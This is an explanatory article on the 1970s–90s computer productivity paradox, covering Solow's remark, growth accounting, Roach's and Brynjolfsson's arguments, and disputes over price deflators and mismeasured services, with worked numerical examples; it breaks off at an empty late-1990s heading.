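# The computer productivity paradox and disputed evidence that AI is speeding up research

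## What was the computer productivity paradox?

In the 1970s and 1980s, American businesses bought more computers every year, and the machines kept getting faster and cheaper. Yet output per hour of work grew far more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s, when computers were rare. Economists called this mismatch the computer productivity paradox, and they argued about its causes from the late 1980s on. Productivity growth picked up after 1995, and by about 2000 most economists accepted that computers had played a large part. There is now a similar argument about artificial intelligence, particularly about whether AI is speeding up research, including the research that improves AI.

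The best-known statement of the paradox is a sentence by Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose early work had helped to found the modern measurement of productivity. It comes from *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), his review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, published in the New York Times on 12 July 1987. Cohen and Zysman argued that the United States could not become a "post-industrial" economy living on services, because it could never sell enough services abroad to pay for the manufactured goods it needed. Solow agreed with them on this point.

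Solow was less patient with another of Cohen and Zysman's beliefs, that a revolution in factory automation had arrived and American industry had failed to exploit it. They had written that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth to make this case. Solow called that a "cop-out". He suspected that they, like everyone else, were embarrassed that what felt like a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. He wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He gave no figures and proposed no explanation.

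### Labour productivity, total factor productivity and deflators

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. A bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work produces 10 loaves an hour. If it makes 1,030 loaves in the same number of hours the next year, its labour productivity has grown by 3%.

The bakery may have managed that only by buying another oven. Total factor productivity, which older sources call multifactor productivity, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it takes the oven into account. Baily and Gordon (1988), in *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*, give the standard formula:

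total factor productivity growth = output growth − α × (growth of labour) − (1 − α) × (growth of capital)

Here α is labour's share of income. Suppose a country's output grows 3% in a year, hours worked grow 1%, capital grows 4%, and labour receives 70% of income. Labour productivity grows by 3 − 1 = 2%. Total factor productivity grows by 3 − (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 4) = 1.1%. The other 0.9 percentage points of labour productivity growth come from capital deepening, which is an increase in the amount of equipment per hour of work.

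Growth accounting extends the same subtraction by dividing capital into types. If computers make up 2% of total costs in this imaginary country and their quantity grows 25% a year, they contribute 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 percentage points to the 3% growth of output. Other capital, with 28% of costs and growth of 2.5%, contributes 0.7 points. Labour contributes another 0.7, and the remaining 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity. Because this figure is a remainder, any error in the other terms ends up in it.

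Measuring productivity requires quantities, but statisticians mostly start from sums of money. They use a price index, called a price deflator, to convert spending in current money into real output. If a bank's revenue rises 5% and the deflator for banking rises 3%, the bank's real output is recorded as growing about 2%. If prices actually rose only 1%, real output grew about 4%, and half of the growth is missing from the statistics.

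The deflator matters more for computers than for almost anything else. From early 1986 the US national accounts used a hedonic price index for computers, which adjusts for quality by pricing characteristics such as speed and memory. Baily and Gordon report that this index fell 14% a year between 1969 and 1987. A firm that spent the same amount on computers two years in a row was therefore counted as buying about 16% more in real terms the second year.

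### The slowdown after 1973

Solow's remark mattered because productivity growth had slowed sharply. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports official figures in which US labour productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1% a year afterwards. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at the earlier labour productivity growth rate, compared with about 63 years at the later one.

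Baily and Gordon described much the same situation in 1988. They estimated that output per hour in American business grew 2.94% a year before 1973 and 1.02% a year from 1973 to 1987. Had the earlier pace held, an hour of work in 1987 would have produced about 30% more than it did. Productivity growth also slowed outside the United States. Macdonald, Anderson and Kimbel, in *Measurement or Management?*, quote an estimate that total factor productivity growth in 18 rich countries fell from 3.25% a year in 1961–73 to 1.09% in 1974–92.

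In *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, Brynjolfsson (1993) estimated that the computing power in use in the US economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970. Real investment in computers grew 24% a year between 1979 and 1987, according to Baily and Gordon. They also found that productivity growth had recovered in manufacturing, where output per hour grew 3.39% a year from 1979 to 1987, faster than before 1973. In the rest of the economy outside farming, output per hour grew 0.33% a year. Measured productivity rose enormously in the factories that made computers but little or not at all in the offices, banks and shops that used them.

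Solow did not say which measure of productivity he meant. Triplett thinks it must have been total factor productivity. The choice matters because giving workers more computers should raise a business's labour productivity through capital deepening, even if its total factor productivity stays flat. But both measures had slowed, so the puzzle remains with either one.

### Three questions in one

People who argued about the paradox were often answering different questions: whether computers repaid their cost to the businesses that bought them, whether they had caused or worsened the slowdown after 1973, and whether they would bring back fast growth. An answer to one of these settles very little about the others. A business can earn a good return on its computers while national growth falls for other reasons, such as oil prices. Computers were also a small part of the country's capital, so even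 an excellent return on them might barely show up in the national figures.

Triplett saw that the paradox mixed two issues. Taken literally, it is the puzzle of why output did not grow faster as firms invested more in computers, but people cared about it because they hoped computers would reverse the productivity slowdown. He also pointed to the sentence before Solow's famous one, which mentions what everyone "feels" to have been a revolution. Triplett took the computer to stand for all the innovation that people believed they saw around them, in new products and services as well as in machines.

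In a 1997 remark that Triplett quotes, Zvi Griliches, a leading economist of technology, called the productivity slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". He thought economists should be asking what was happening to science and inventiveness, and whether the slowdown was permanent. The timing gives his view some support, because productivity growth dropped abruptly in the early 1970s, whereas computers spread gradually over decades. If he was right, slow national growth was not evidence against computers, and a later recovery would not, on its own, be evidence in their favour.

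Attewell (1994), in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, describes another defense of computers against the national figures, a 1986 suggestion that growth might have been even worse without them. Attewell accepted this as a reasonable answer to figures for a whole sector. But it did not explain why, in studies comparing industries, heavy buyers of information technology (IT, meaning computers, software and communications equipment) tended to improve less than light buyers.

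### Roach and the white-collar worker

Stephen Roach, an economist at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, did more than anyone to turn the general unease into a specific criticism. He was optimistic at first. In the mid-1980s, he argued in *Macrorealities of the Information Economy* that office workers had been unproductive because they had so little equipment. He counted managers, professionals, technicians, sales staff and their support staff as "information workers". In the mid-1960s, each of them had about half as much high-tech capital as a production worker had basic industrial capital, but by 1983 the amounts were equal. Since information workers worked about 60% of all hours, Roach thought national productivity might soon revive.

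It did not come, and Roach changed his mind. In April 1987, three months before Solow's review, he published a Morgan Stanley study, *America's Technology Dilemma*. *Technology and the Services Sector*, a chapter he published in 1988, compared IT with productivity industry by industry. Service industries owned 84% of the country's IT capital, but their productivity growth had slowed, while growth had sped up among the goods producers that owned the rest.

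| Industry | IT as share of capital, 1985 | Productivity growth a year, 1973–79 | Productivity growth a year, 1979–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods producers | 6.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| All services | 15.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Communications | 53.4% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 27.3% | −0.1% | −1.3% |
| Miscellaneous services | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 11.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
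| Real estate | 9.7% | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Public utilities | 3.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Transportation | 1.1% | 1.5% | −1.2% |

Finance was his best example. IT had risen from under 5% of the industry's capital in the 1970s to over a quarter in 1985, while the industry's productivity was falling. The other industries in the table support his argument less. Productivity deteriorated most in transportation, which had almost no IT. In trade, the IT share of capital more than quadrupled and productivity growth sped up. The table is weak evidence about computers either way, because it covers so few industries and many other things affected each of them, including airline deregulation and the oil shocks.

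Some economists objected to Roach's argument on the grounds that nobody can measure the output of services properly. Roach agreed that the measurements were bad, but said they had been bad since the 1950s. An error of constant size lowers measured productivity but does not change its growth rate, and he saw no conclusive evidence that the errors had got worse in the years when growth fell. He conceded more to the objection that it was too early to judge. Managers might still be learning to use computers well, he said, and his verdict on the payoff was "not much at least, not yet". He still put much of the blame on managers, who bought each new generation of machines without any good way to tell whether the last one had been worth the money.

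In Roach's most quoted figures, output per production worker rose 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell 6.6%. He concluded that he had "isolated America's productivity shortfall" in the part of the economy with the most white-collar workers and the most high-tech capital.

Brynjolfsson, then a young researcher at MIT, took these numbers from a 1991 article by Roach and showed that they did not support that conclusion. His example was a program that plans delivery routes so well that a firm can replace two truckers with one clerk. In an illustration with figures invented here, a haulage firm delivers 1,000 loads a month with 20 truckers and 4 clerks. After installing the program, it delivers the same number with 18 truckers and 5 clerks. Output per trucker has risen 11% and output per clerk has fallen 20%, which looks just like Roach's result. Yet output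 per employee has risen 4%, so the program has made the firm more productive.

Something like this was probably happening. Brynjolfsson cites work by the economists Ernst Berndt and Catherine Morrison, who found that IT in manufacturing tended to go with more white-collar labour and less blue-collar labour. His argument rebuts the claim that white-collar workers in particular were at fault. But output per employee rises in the haulage firm, whereas output per hour across all workers outside manufacturing was barely growing, and a shift between truckers and clerks can't explain that.

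### Four candidate explanations

Brynjolfsson sorted the proposals then in circulation into four groups:

- Mismeasurement: the benefits are real, but the statistics on outputs and inputs miss them.
- Lags: the benefits arrive years after the purchase, once people and organisations have learned to use the machines.
- Redistribution: a firm gains from its computers at the expense of its rivals, so the economy as a whole gains nothing.
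- Mismanagement: managers buy too many computers or use them badly, and there is little benefit to find.

Mismeasurement or lags could explain the paradox even if computers worked well. Redistribution and mismanagement both imply that the economy was getting little for its money, and anyone who blamed mismanagement also had to explain why firms kept buying computers. In 1993 Brynjolfsson leaned towards mismeasurement, though he thought it was too early to say whether the payoff from IT had really been poor.

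The main dates in the dispute run as follows:

- April 1987: Roach publishes *America's Technology Dilemma*.
- July 1987: Solow's review appears in the New York Times.
- 1988: Baily and Gordon publish their study of computers and measurement error.
- 1989: David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, argues from history that economists should judge the information revolution over a much longer period.
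- December 1993: Brynjolfsson publishes his review of the evidence and the four explanations.
- 1995: the year from which economists later date the pickup in US productivity growth.
- April 1997: the Canadian research centre CSLS holds a conference on the paradox in Ottawa, with Griliches among the speakers.
- May 1998: Triplett assesses seven explanations. He doubts that mismeasured services are enough to resolve the paradox, and argues that a growing number of new products is not in itself a sign of faster productivity growth.
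- Around 2000: most economists come to accept a large role for computers in the pickup.
- 2004: the fast growth ends. Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, finds that US business labour productivity grew 1.9 percentage points a year more slowly from 2004 to 2015 than from 1995 to 2004.

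## How large an effect should computers have had on the national figures?

Brynjolfsson's four explanations all assume that computers should have had a visible effect on national productivity. Several economists, including Brynjolfsson, questioned that assumption because in the 1980s computers were still a very small part of what businesses used for production.

### Computers in the growth-accounting equation

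With computers as a separate kind of capital, the growth-accounting equation that Triplett uses is, in words:

output growth = s_C × (growth of computer capital) + s_N × (growth of other capital) + s_L × (growth of labour) + total factor productivity growth

Here s_C, s_N and s_L are the shares of computers, other capital and labour in total cost, and they add up to 1. The growth terms refer to quantities, which for capital means the work the machines can do in a year, not their market value. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, give the example of one new PC and two three-year-old PCs that are each half as powerful. The old machines together do as much work as the new one, but they would sell for only about a quarter of its price, because they have one year left of a four-year life. Counted in new PCs, the three machines amount to two units of productive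 capital with a market value of 1¼.

A firm that owns its computers doesn't pay a yearly bill for using them, so economists have to estimate s_C. Oliner and Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, use this formula:

s_C = (r + δ − π) × (value of the computer stock) ÷ (value of output)

The term r is the net return on capital, δ is the depreciation rate, and π is the yearly change in computer prices, which is negative. For personal computers in 1997, the estimates are about 4% for r, about 30% for depreciation and 34% for the fall in price. Because PCs lost value so quickly, they needed a gross return of 68%, the sum of these figures, or about $1,360 a year on a $2,000 PC.

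Growth accounting assumes that r for computers equals the average net return on all business capital. Nobody measured it separately. The reasoning is that if computers earned more, firms would buy more of them and less of other things until the returns were equal. This is a sensible baseline, but growth accounting can't test whether computers were a good investment, because it assumes that they were as good as any other.

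### Brynjolfsson's estimate

Brynjolfsson made a rougher estimate in the early 1990s that is easy to redo with different returns. He put the country's stock of IT at about 10% of a year's national product. If that stock returned 20% a year, national product would be 10% × 20% = 2% higher than it would have been without IT. The stock had taken about 30 years to build up, so IT would have added an average of about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

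| Return on IT | Effect on the level of national product | Effect on growth, a year |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | −2% | −0.07 points |
| 20% | +2% | +0.07 points |
| 40% | +4% | +0.13 points |

Even the difference between a very poor return of −20%, where every $100 of equipment reduces output by $20 a year, and an excellent return of 40% amounts to only 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. The slowdown after 1973 was nearly ten times as large. Ordinary fluctuations were also large. *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (Haimowitz, 1998) reports that US business output grew 1.75% a year from 1987 to 1991 and 3.59% a year from 1992 to 1996. Nobody could have detected an effect of a tenth of a point amid such swings.

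Brynjolfsson also estimated the effect for a single office worker, who had about $10,000 of IT on average. At a 20% return, that IT would raise the worker's output by $2,000 a year, compared with about $100,000 in salary and overheads.

The estimate spreads the gain evenly over 30 years, which is a weak point because much of the stock was recent. Even if half of the stock had arrived in the last ten years, IT would have added 5% × 20% ÷ 10 = 0.1 points a year in that decade, which is too little to notice.

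### Oliner and Sichel, and Jorgenson and Stiroh

Two more careful studies followed. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, examined the complaint that companies had spent billions of dollars on IT and got little for it. Brainard and Perry (1994) describe the study's method in *Editors' Summary*. Business equipment and buildings earned an average net return of 12.3% a year from 1970 to 1992. If computers earned the same net return, which required a gross return of 36.6%, they contributed 0.15 percentage points a year to the growth of output. Their contribution to the growth of net output, which excludes what goes into replacing worn-out and obsolete capital, was less than 0.1 points.

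The contribution was small because computers made up only 2% of the value of the country's business equipment and buildings in 1993. Oliner and Sichel compared them with railroads, which made up about 18% of American capital in 1890.

Computers alone may have been too narrow a category. Oliner and Sichel also looked at information processing equipment as a whole, which includes things like telephone systems and photocopiers. It made up nearly 12% of the capital stock and contributed about 0.3 points a year. They also tried adding software and the people who worked with computers to computer hardware, using software sales, employment in computer services and the budgets of companies' IT departments. Together these contributed 0.4 points a year in 1987–93, roughly double the contribution of hardware alone. Including every category brought the total for those years to 0.5 points, which is no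 longer trivial. Brainard and Perry concluded that the usual focus on hardware had been too narrow.

In *Computers And Growth*, Jorgenson and Stiroh (1995) combined official investment data with an industry census of the computers in use. They assumed that a computer does the same amount of work every year until its owner retires it. They estimated that the price of computer services fell 23% a year between 1958 and 1992, while the quantity grew 53% a year. Even so, computers provided only 1.8% of the services of all capital in 1993, according to updated figures they gave Triplett. Labour earns most of national income, so the computers' share of total cost was smaller still.

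Triplett compared the two studies and found them compatible. Haimowitz, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, later repeated the calculation with newer capital data and got a higher figure. Computers had an average share of 0.89% and grew 35% a year, which gives a contribution of 0.31 percentage points.

| Study | Inputs included | Period | Contribution to growth, points a year | Output growth a year |
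|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | Computers | 1970–79 | 0.09 | 3.42% |
| Oliner and Sichel | Computers | 1980–92 | 0.21 | 2.27% |
| Oliner and Sichel | Information processing equipment | 1980–92 | 0.35 | 2.27% |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | Computers | 1979–85 | 0.15 | 2.35% |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | Computers | 1985–90 | 0.14 | 3.09% |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | Computers | 1990–96 | 0.12 | 2.36% |
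| Haimowitz | Computers | 1972–96 | 0.31 | 2.90% |

Most of these contributions are well above Brynjolfsson's 0.06, even though they mostly cover computers alone and he counted all IT. The main reason is that he measured the stock by its value in money. Growth accounting uses the quantity of computing, which grew much faster than its value because prices kept falling. The estimates differ by a factor of two or more, but all are much smaller than the productivity slowdown.

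### What if computers earned far more than other capital?

In the early 1990s, some studies of individual firms suggested that computers earned much higher returns than other equipment. Oliner and Sichel therefore repeated their calculation assuming above-normal returns. The estimated contribution of computers to growth rose from about 0.2 percentage points a year to 0.3 or 0.4.

Haimowitz went further by including gains that a firm's investment might bring to other firms. His example is Henry Ford's assembly line, which rival carmakers learned from. Some economists thought such spillovers made the true return on capital several times what its owners received. Haimowitz raised the net return on computers from 13% to between 36% and 64%, depending on whose estimate he used, which increased their contribution from 0.31 points to between 0.45 and 0.60.

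By the formula for s_C, computers' contribution is proportional to their gross return. A gross return of about 37% gave 0.21 points a year in the 1980s. Adding a full point a year, which would have offset about half of the slowdown, would have required a gross return of roughly 175%, and nobody had evidence of a return near that level across the whole economy.

Looking back in 2000, Oliner and Sichel concluded that there had been no computer productivity paradox, only "unrealistic expectations".

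### Growth and productivity are different questions

Triplett pointed out that growth accounting can explain why computers did not make output grow faster. But he took the paradox to be about total factor productivity, which is a separate term in the equation, so he thought the small contribution of computers did little to resolve it.

The standard calculation also relies on an assumed return on computers, and an error in that assumption would distort the estimate of total factor productivity growth. Suppose computers are estimated to add 0.2 points of growth a year. If they actually added 0.4, the extra 0.2 would be counted as total factor productivity growth. If they added nothing, total factor productivity growth would be understated by 0.2 points. Either error would be as large as all the total factor productivity growth recorded after 1973. The method also doesn't explain the slowdown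 itself, since, as Oliner and Sichel admitted in 2000, it attributes most of the slowdown to an unexplained drop in total factor productivity.

Useful computers might still leave total factor productivity unchanged, though, if they only replace other inputs that cost the same. Suppose an insurance office has ten clerks, each costing $30,000 a year, who process 10,000 claims a year. The office replaces one clerk with a computer system that also costs $30,000 a year, and still processes 10,000 claims. Output per clerk rises 11%, from 1,000 claims to 1,111, but total factor productivity does not change, because the office still uses $300,000 of labour and capital to do the same work. If the $30,000 system replaced two clerks, the office would need only $270,000 of inputs, and its total factor productivity would rise 11%.

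Now suppose the price of the first system falls to $20,000 a year. The office saves $10,000, but its total factor productivity still doesn't change, because it is doing the same work with the same nine clerks and the same machines. The technical progress took place at the computer manufacturer, which learned to make the system with fewer resources, so it counts toward the computer industry's total factor productivity.

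American industries followed this pattern fairly closely. Stiroh (1998), in *Computers, Productivity, and Input Substitution*, studied data by sector from 1947 to 1991. Total factor productivity grew strongly in the sector that made computers and hardly at all after 1973 in the sectors that used them. He found that the computer revolution in those sectors consisted largely of substituting computers for other inputs. This substitution raised labour productivity in industries that used computers heavily, as Triplett notes, but the share of computers was too small to raise it much in the country as a whole.

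Triplett cautioned that if the official price index for computers fell too fast, firms had acquired less computing power than the figures suggested, and there had been less substitution. That would weaken Stiroh's account, but it would not support the belief that computers should have transformed national growth, because a smaller increase in computing power would have contributed even less to growth.

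### What the national figures could not settle

The small-share argument undermined both camps' use of the national figures. For most of the 1980s and early 1990s, those figures would have looked much the same whether computers had paid off well or not. Slow growth was therefore not evidence that managers had wasted their money on computers, nor was a good year or two proof that the spending had succeeded.

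People who accepted the arithmetic could still disagree about the future. Brynjolfsson noted that the stock of IT was growing so fast that, if computers were productive, the effect should become noticeable at the national level "in the near future". Oliner and Sichel were more doubtful in 1994. They calculated that computers would add substantially to productivity growth if the net return on hardware and software climbed from about 13% in 1993 to 50% by 2003. But they saw no direct evidence that returns had jumped, and the computer stock was not growing any faster than before, as it should have been if firms had suddenly learned to use computers better. Productivity growth began to pick up in 1995, and by 2000 Oliner and Sichel, using essentially the same method, attributed most of the pickup to IT.

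The argument that computers were too small a share of costs to have a visible effect also works much less well for single industries. Roach had found that IT made up 27% of the capital in finance and insurance in 1985. If capital accounted for 30% of that industry's costs, IT accounted for about 8%, and growth of 15% a year in the quantity of IT would have added 1.2 points a year to output growth. An effect of that size should have been visible, yet the industry's measured productivity was falling by 1.3% a year. Economists who believed that computers raised productivity therefore had to examine more closely how statisticians measured the output of banks and insurers.

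## Were the statistics missing what computers produced?

The finance, insurance and real estate sector invested heavily in computers in the 1980s, yet its output per hour was falling, according to official figures. Those figures may have been wrong, because a poor price deflator can cause improvements in service to be counted as inflation.

### How a better service becomes inflation

An imaginary bank has 10,000 customers, who each pay $100 a year for an account. The bank installs cash machines, so customers no longer have to reach a branch before it closes, and raises the fee to $105. The machines are worth exactly $5 a year to each customer. A statistician who tracks the price of "a bank account" sees a 5% price rise and concludes that output has not changed. If the statistician treated the new account as a better product, the price would be flat and output would be up 5%.

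| | Before | After, quality ignored | After, quality counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees collected | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Price index | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| Real output | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Real output per hour | $50 | $50 | $52.50 |

The gain also doesn't show up in the statistics if the bank doesn't charge for the machines. Revenue and the recorded price stay the same, so recorded output does too.

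Brynjolfsson noticed that managers credited IT with improving quality, variety, speed and customer service, the things productivity statistics measure worst. For example, a clothing manufacturer might use computers to offer shirts in more colours and sizes. Shorter production runs raise the cost of each shirt, so the firm looks less productive than a rival that makes a single kind, even if customers value the choice.

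### Banks, insurers and airlines

In the 1980s, official practice was often cruder than this. Baily and Gordon found that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, inferred the growth of banks' output from the growth of their workforce. So recorded output per worker in banking could hardly change, and from 1973 to 1987 it grew 0.05% a year. Meanwhile, the number of checks banks processed per hour of work rose from 265 in 1971 to 825 in 1986.

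The bureau's method for insurance was stranger, because it used medical prices to deflate medical insurance. Suppose a policy costs $100, of which $90 pays for nine visits to a doctor and $10 covers the insurer's costs and profit. Years later the same policy costs $465, because each visit now costs $50 and the insurer keeps $15. Medical prices have risen fivefold, so the bureau would divide $465 by five to get $93, then subtract $90 for the visits at their old price, leaving $3 of insurance output. That is 70% less than the original $10, although the insurer is doing the same work as before.

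The bureau's airline price index left out discount fares. In the index, fares almost tripled between 1972 and 1986, although the amount passengers paid per mile rose only about 60%. Output per airline employee fell 0.2% a year in the national accounts but grew 3.6% a year in a separate Bureau of Labor Statistics index, which neither agency used for the national figures.

Baily and Gordon made a rough estimate of the total error in the official productivity growth figures for finance, insurance and real estate. They supposed, for instance, that banks' true productivity had grown 2% a year before 1973 and 3% a year afterwards. On these assumptions, the figures understated the sector's growth by 1.1 points a year before 1973 and 2.3 points a year after. Brynjolfsson later cited the 2.3 points as evidence of mismeasurement, but only the 1.2-point increase in the error helps to explain a slowdown.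 If the assumptions are right, the sector's productivity growth fell from about 2.5% to 1.8%, rather than from 1.4% to −0.5% as the official figures showed.

Better measurement does not always reveal faster growth, however. Triplett reviewed several alternative measures of banking output, which he thought made more sense than the official ones, but they did not seem to grow any faster. Cash machines saved banks little or nothing. A transaction at a machine cost about half as much as one with a teller, but customers made about twice as many to do the same amount of business. The benefit was convenience, which banks mostly did not charge for, and nobody knew how much it was worth.

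### Griliches and the Boskin Commission

In *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Griliches (1994) argued that the productivity effects of computers were "likely to be quite real" but largely invisible in the data. Statisticians could measure output reasonably well in agriculture, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities, but not in the rest of the economy, including construction, trade, finance, other services and government. The measurable sectors had shrunk from 48.7% of the economy in 1947 to 40.3% in 1969 and 30.9% in 1990, and over three-quarters of spending on computers was in the other sectors.

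He found errors in the measurable sectors too. Generic drugs cost about half as much as the original brands and took between half and three-quarters of the market. Statisticians treated each generic as a separate product, so the price index did not fall when patients switched to it. Spending on drugs did fall, so the industry appeared to be producing less.

Manufacturing offers a rough check on Griliches's argument because its output is easier to measure. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that labour productivity grew 5.7% a year from 1990 to 1996 in the manufacturing sectors that invested heavily in computers, compared with 2.6% in other manufacturing. Before 1973, it had grown slightly more slowly in the first group. The article took this as a sign that measurement errors were hiding similar gains in services. But capital deepening,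 an increase in capital per worker, could also explain the faster growth in labour productivity. Stiroh's study found that total factor productivity growth had fallen in industries that used computers heavily. Triplett points out that these included makers of stone, clay and glass products, whose output has no well-known measurement problems.

Almost three years after Griliches's address, a commission that the Senate Finance Committee had appointed put a number on the errors in consumer prices. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) estimated that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It gave four main reasons:

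- Shoppers switch to goods that have become relatively cheaper, but the index prices a fixed basket.
- Shoppers move to discount stores, and the index largely misses the saving.
- Products improve in ways that the index records as price rises or ignores.
- New products enter the index late or never.

The commission was mainly concerned with the federal budget, because the government raises pensions and tax brackets in line with the index. But the national accounts use the same price data, so some of the error carries over into real output. Griliches put consumer spending at 68% of GDP, so if the whole 1.1 points had carried over, measured real GDP growth would have been about 0.75 points a year too low.

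### Had the errors grown?

An error of 0.75 points is large compared with productivity growth of 1.1% a year, but it does not explain why growth slowed. If true growth had been one point higher than the official figure in every year since 1948, labour productivity growth would have fallen from 3.9% to 2.1% after 1973, instead of from 2.9% to 1.1%, which is a slowdown of 1.8 points in both cases. Measurement errors could account for the slowdown only if they became worse after 1973 or if the badly measured sectors became a larger part of the economy.

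Baily and Gordon added a second condition, that the error must affect final output. Railways carry freight mostly for business customers. If statisticians underestimate railway output, they also underestimate what those customers use up, so they credit the railways' productivity growth to those customers and the national total does not change. An error in the price of holiday flights does reduce the national total.

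Few of the errors that Baily and Gordon found met both conditions. Consumer spending on business services and air travel, where they had the best evidence, was 4.1% of national product. Even if the official figures had missed an extra 3 points of growth a year there, that would have explained only 0.12 points of the slowdown, though they thought further research might raise this to 0.2. Changes in the quality of the workforce, which were unrelated to what computers produced, explained another 0.3 points. In total, measurement could explain about 0.5 points of the roughly 1.5-point slowdown.

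They also recalculated productivity growth without the industries whose figures they trusted least: services, finance, insurance, real estate, construction and transport. Growth in the remaining industries still fell from 3.37% a year before 1973 to 1.86% afterwards, a drop of 1.51 percentage points, compared with 1.83 for all business. Productivity growth slowed most in mining and utilities, whose output is relatively easy to measure.

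Griliches pointed out that the sectors whose output is easy to measure had shrunk as a share of the economy. This could have made the official figures miss more growth than before, but the shift was too small to explain the slowdown. Between 1969 and 1990 the hard-to-measure share rose by 9.4 percentage points. If the figures missed 2 points of growth a year in those sectors, the shift would have lowered measured national growth by an extra 0.094 × 2 = 0.19 points a year. To account for the whole slowdown of 1.8 points, the figures would have had to miss about 19 points of growth a year in every hard-to-measure sector.

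The Boskin Commission found one error that began after 1973. In 1978 the Bureau of Labor Statistics accidentally introduced a mistake in the formula for combining prices, which added about 0.2 percentage points a year to measured inflation until the bureau corrected it in 1996. The commission thought the index had probably overstated inflation by a large amount for at least a couple of decades, but that does not show the bias was smaller before 1973.

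Triplett also objected that mismeasurement should have increased gradually as the economy changed, whereas productivity growth dropped abruptly. He concluded that poor measurement of services might have hidden part of computers' contribution, but probably not enough to resolve the paradox.

### Counting new products

Many business economists were unconvinced because they saw so many new products. Triplett thought they were counting on the wrong scale. Suppose all productivity growth comes from new products, and 10 of an economy's 100 products are new this year. To keep growing at the same rate, the economy needs 11 new products next year and 12 the year after. By the tenth year it needs 26, and by the twentieth it needs 67 (Triplett gives 62, which seems to be a slip). An observer who counts new products on an arithmetic scale sees nearly seven times as many as at the start and thinks there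 has been a revolution. A logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, would show that the growth rate has stayed the same.

The variety of products in American grocery stores, often cited as evidence of an explosion of choice, grew about 6% a year from 1948 to 1972 but 3.5% a year from 1972 to 1994. The average store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994, so it added more products in the second period, but from a larger base. If variety is a form of unmeasured output, the statistics understated growth more before 1973 than after.

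The products themselves may also have mattered less. William Nordhaus, commenting on Baily and Gordon's paper, found dozens of breakfast cereals at his local grocery store and asked how much worse off people would be with half as many. He also listed services that had got worse, such as doctors' house calls and the free windshield cleaning that used to come with a tank of gasoline. Triplett admitted that nobody had done the historical research comparing the new products of the 1990s with those of earlier decades, such as the car or television. His argument shows that a long list of inventions is poor evidence of faster growth, but it can't show that growth wasn't speeding up.

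### Did computer prices really fall so fast?

Some critics thought instead that the statistics exaggerated the output of computers. Griliches reports that about a third of the recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s came from the new hedonic price index, so if the index overstated computer output, it also overstated the recovery.

Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, made two objections to the index. One was that such a steep fall in prices was unprecedented. Triplett answered that researchers had since found similar declines for computers in France, for medical scanners and for cars in the early 1900s. The fall in computer prices had seemed unprecedented because official statistics had missed the earlier declines.

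Denison also objected that hedonic indexes measured what buyers would pay for a better machine, whereas the national accounts should measure what it cost to produce. He wanted growth in capital to reflect only saving and investment, with all advances in knowledge counted separately. The output of the machinery industry that included computers had risen 120% between 1973 and 1986, but Baily and Gordon calculated that it would have fallen 2% if Denison's method were followed in full. They preferred to credit an invention to the industry that made it. Triplett added that hedonic indexes could reflect production costs as well as buyers' preferences, and that there was no evidence the two diverged for computers.

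Computer users had a more practical complaint. A new PC might be several times as powerful as the old one, but they still used it to type letters, and no faster than before. Triplett replied that the buyer had still paid for the extra capacity. The typist's speed was usually what limited the work, and that is no reason to change the price index for the machine.

In 1997 Paul McCarthy argued that the computer price index was falling too fast. Computers came with software already installed, and software prices were falling more slowly than hardware prices, so he reasoned that the whole package must be improving more slowly than the hardware. Triplett showed that McCarthy had misunderstood how statisticians calculated the index. Suppose that an old PC and a new one both cost $2,000, that the new one's extra speed and memory are worth $600, and that its better software is worth $100. The statisticians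 adjusted only for the hardware, so they compared $2,000 with $2,600 and recorded a 23% fall in price. If they had included the software, they would have compared $2,000 with $2,700 and recorded a 26% fall. Leaving out the software therefore made the index fall too slowly, unless the omission also distorted the estimated value of speed and memory.

Triplett made the stronger case in these exchanges, but accepting Denison's view would not have solved the paradox. Brynjolfsson explains that the industries using computers would then have bought less computing power than the statistics suggested, so some of the productivity growth credited to computer makers would belong to those industries instead. But recorded growth in the output of computers would also be lower.

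### New rules in the late 1990s

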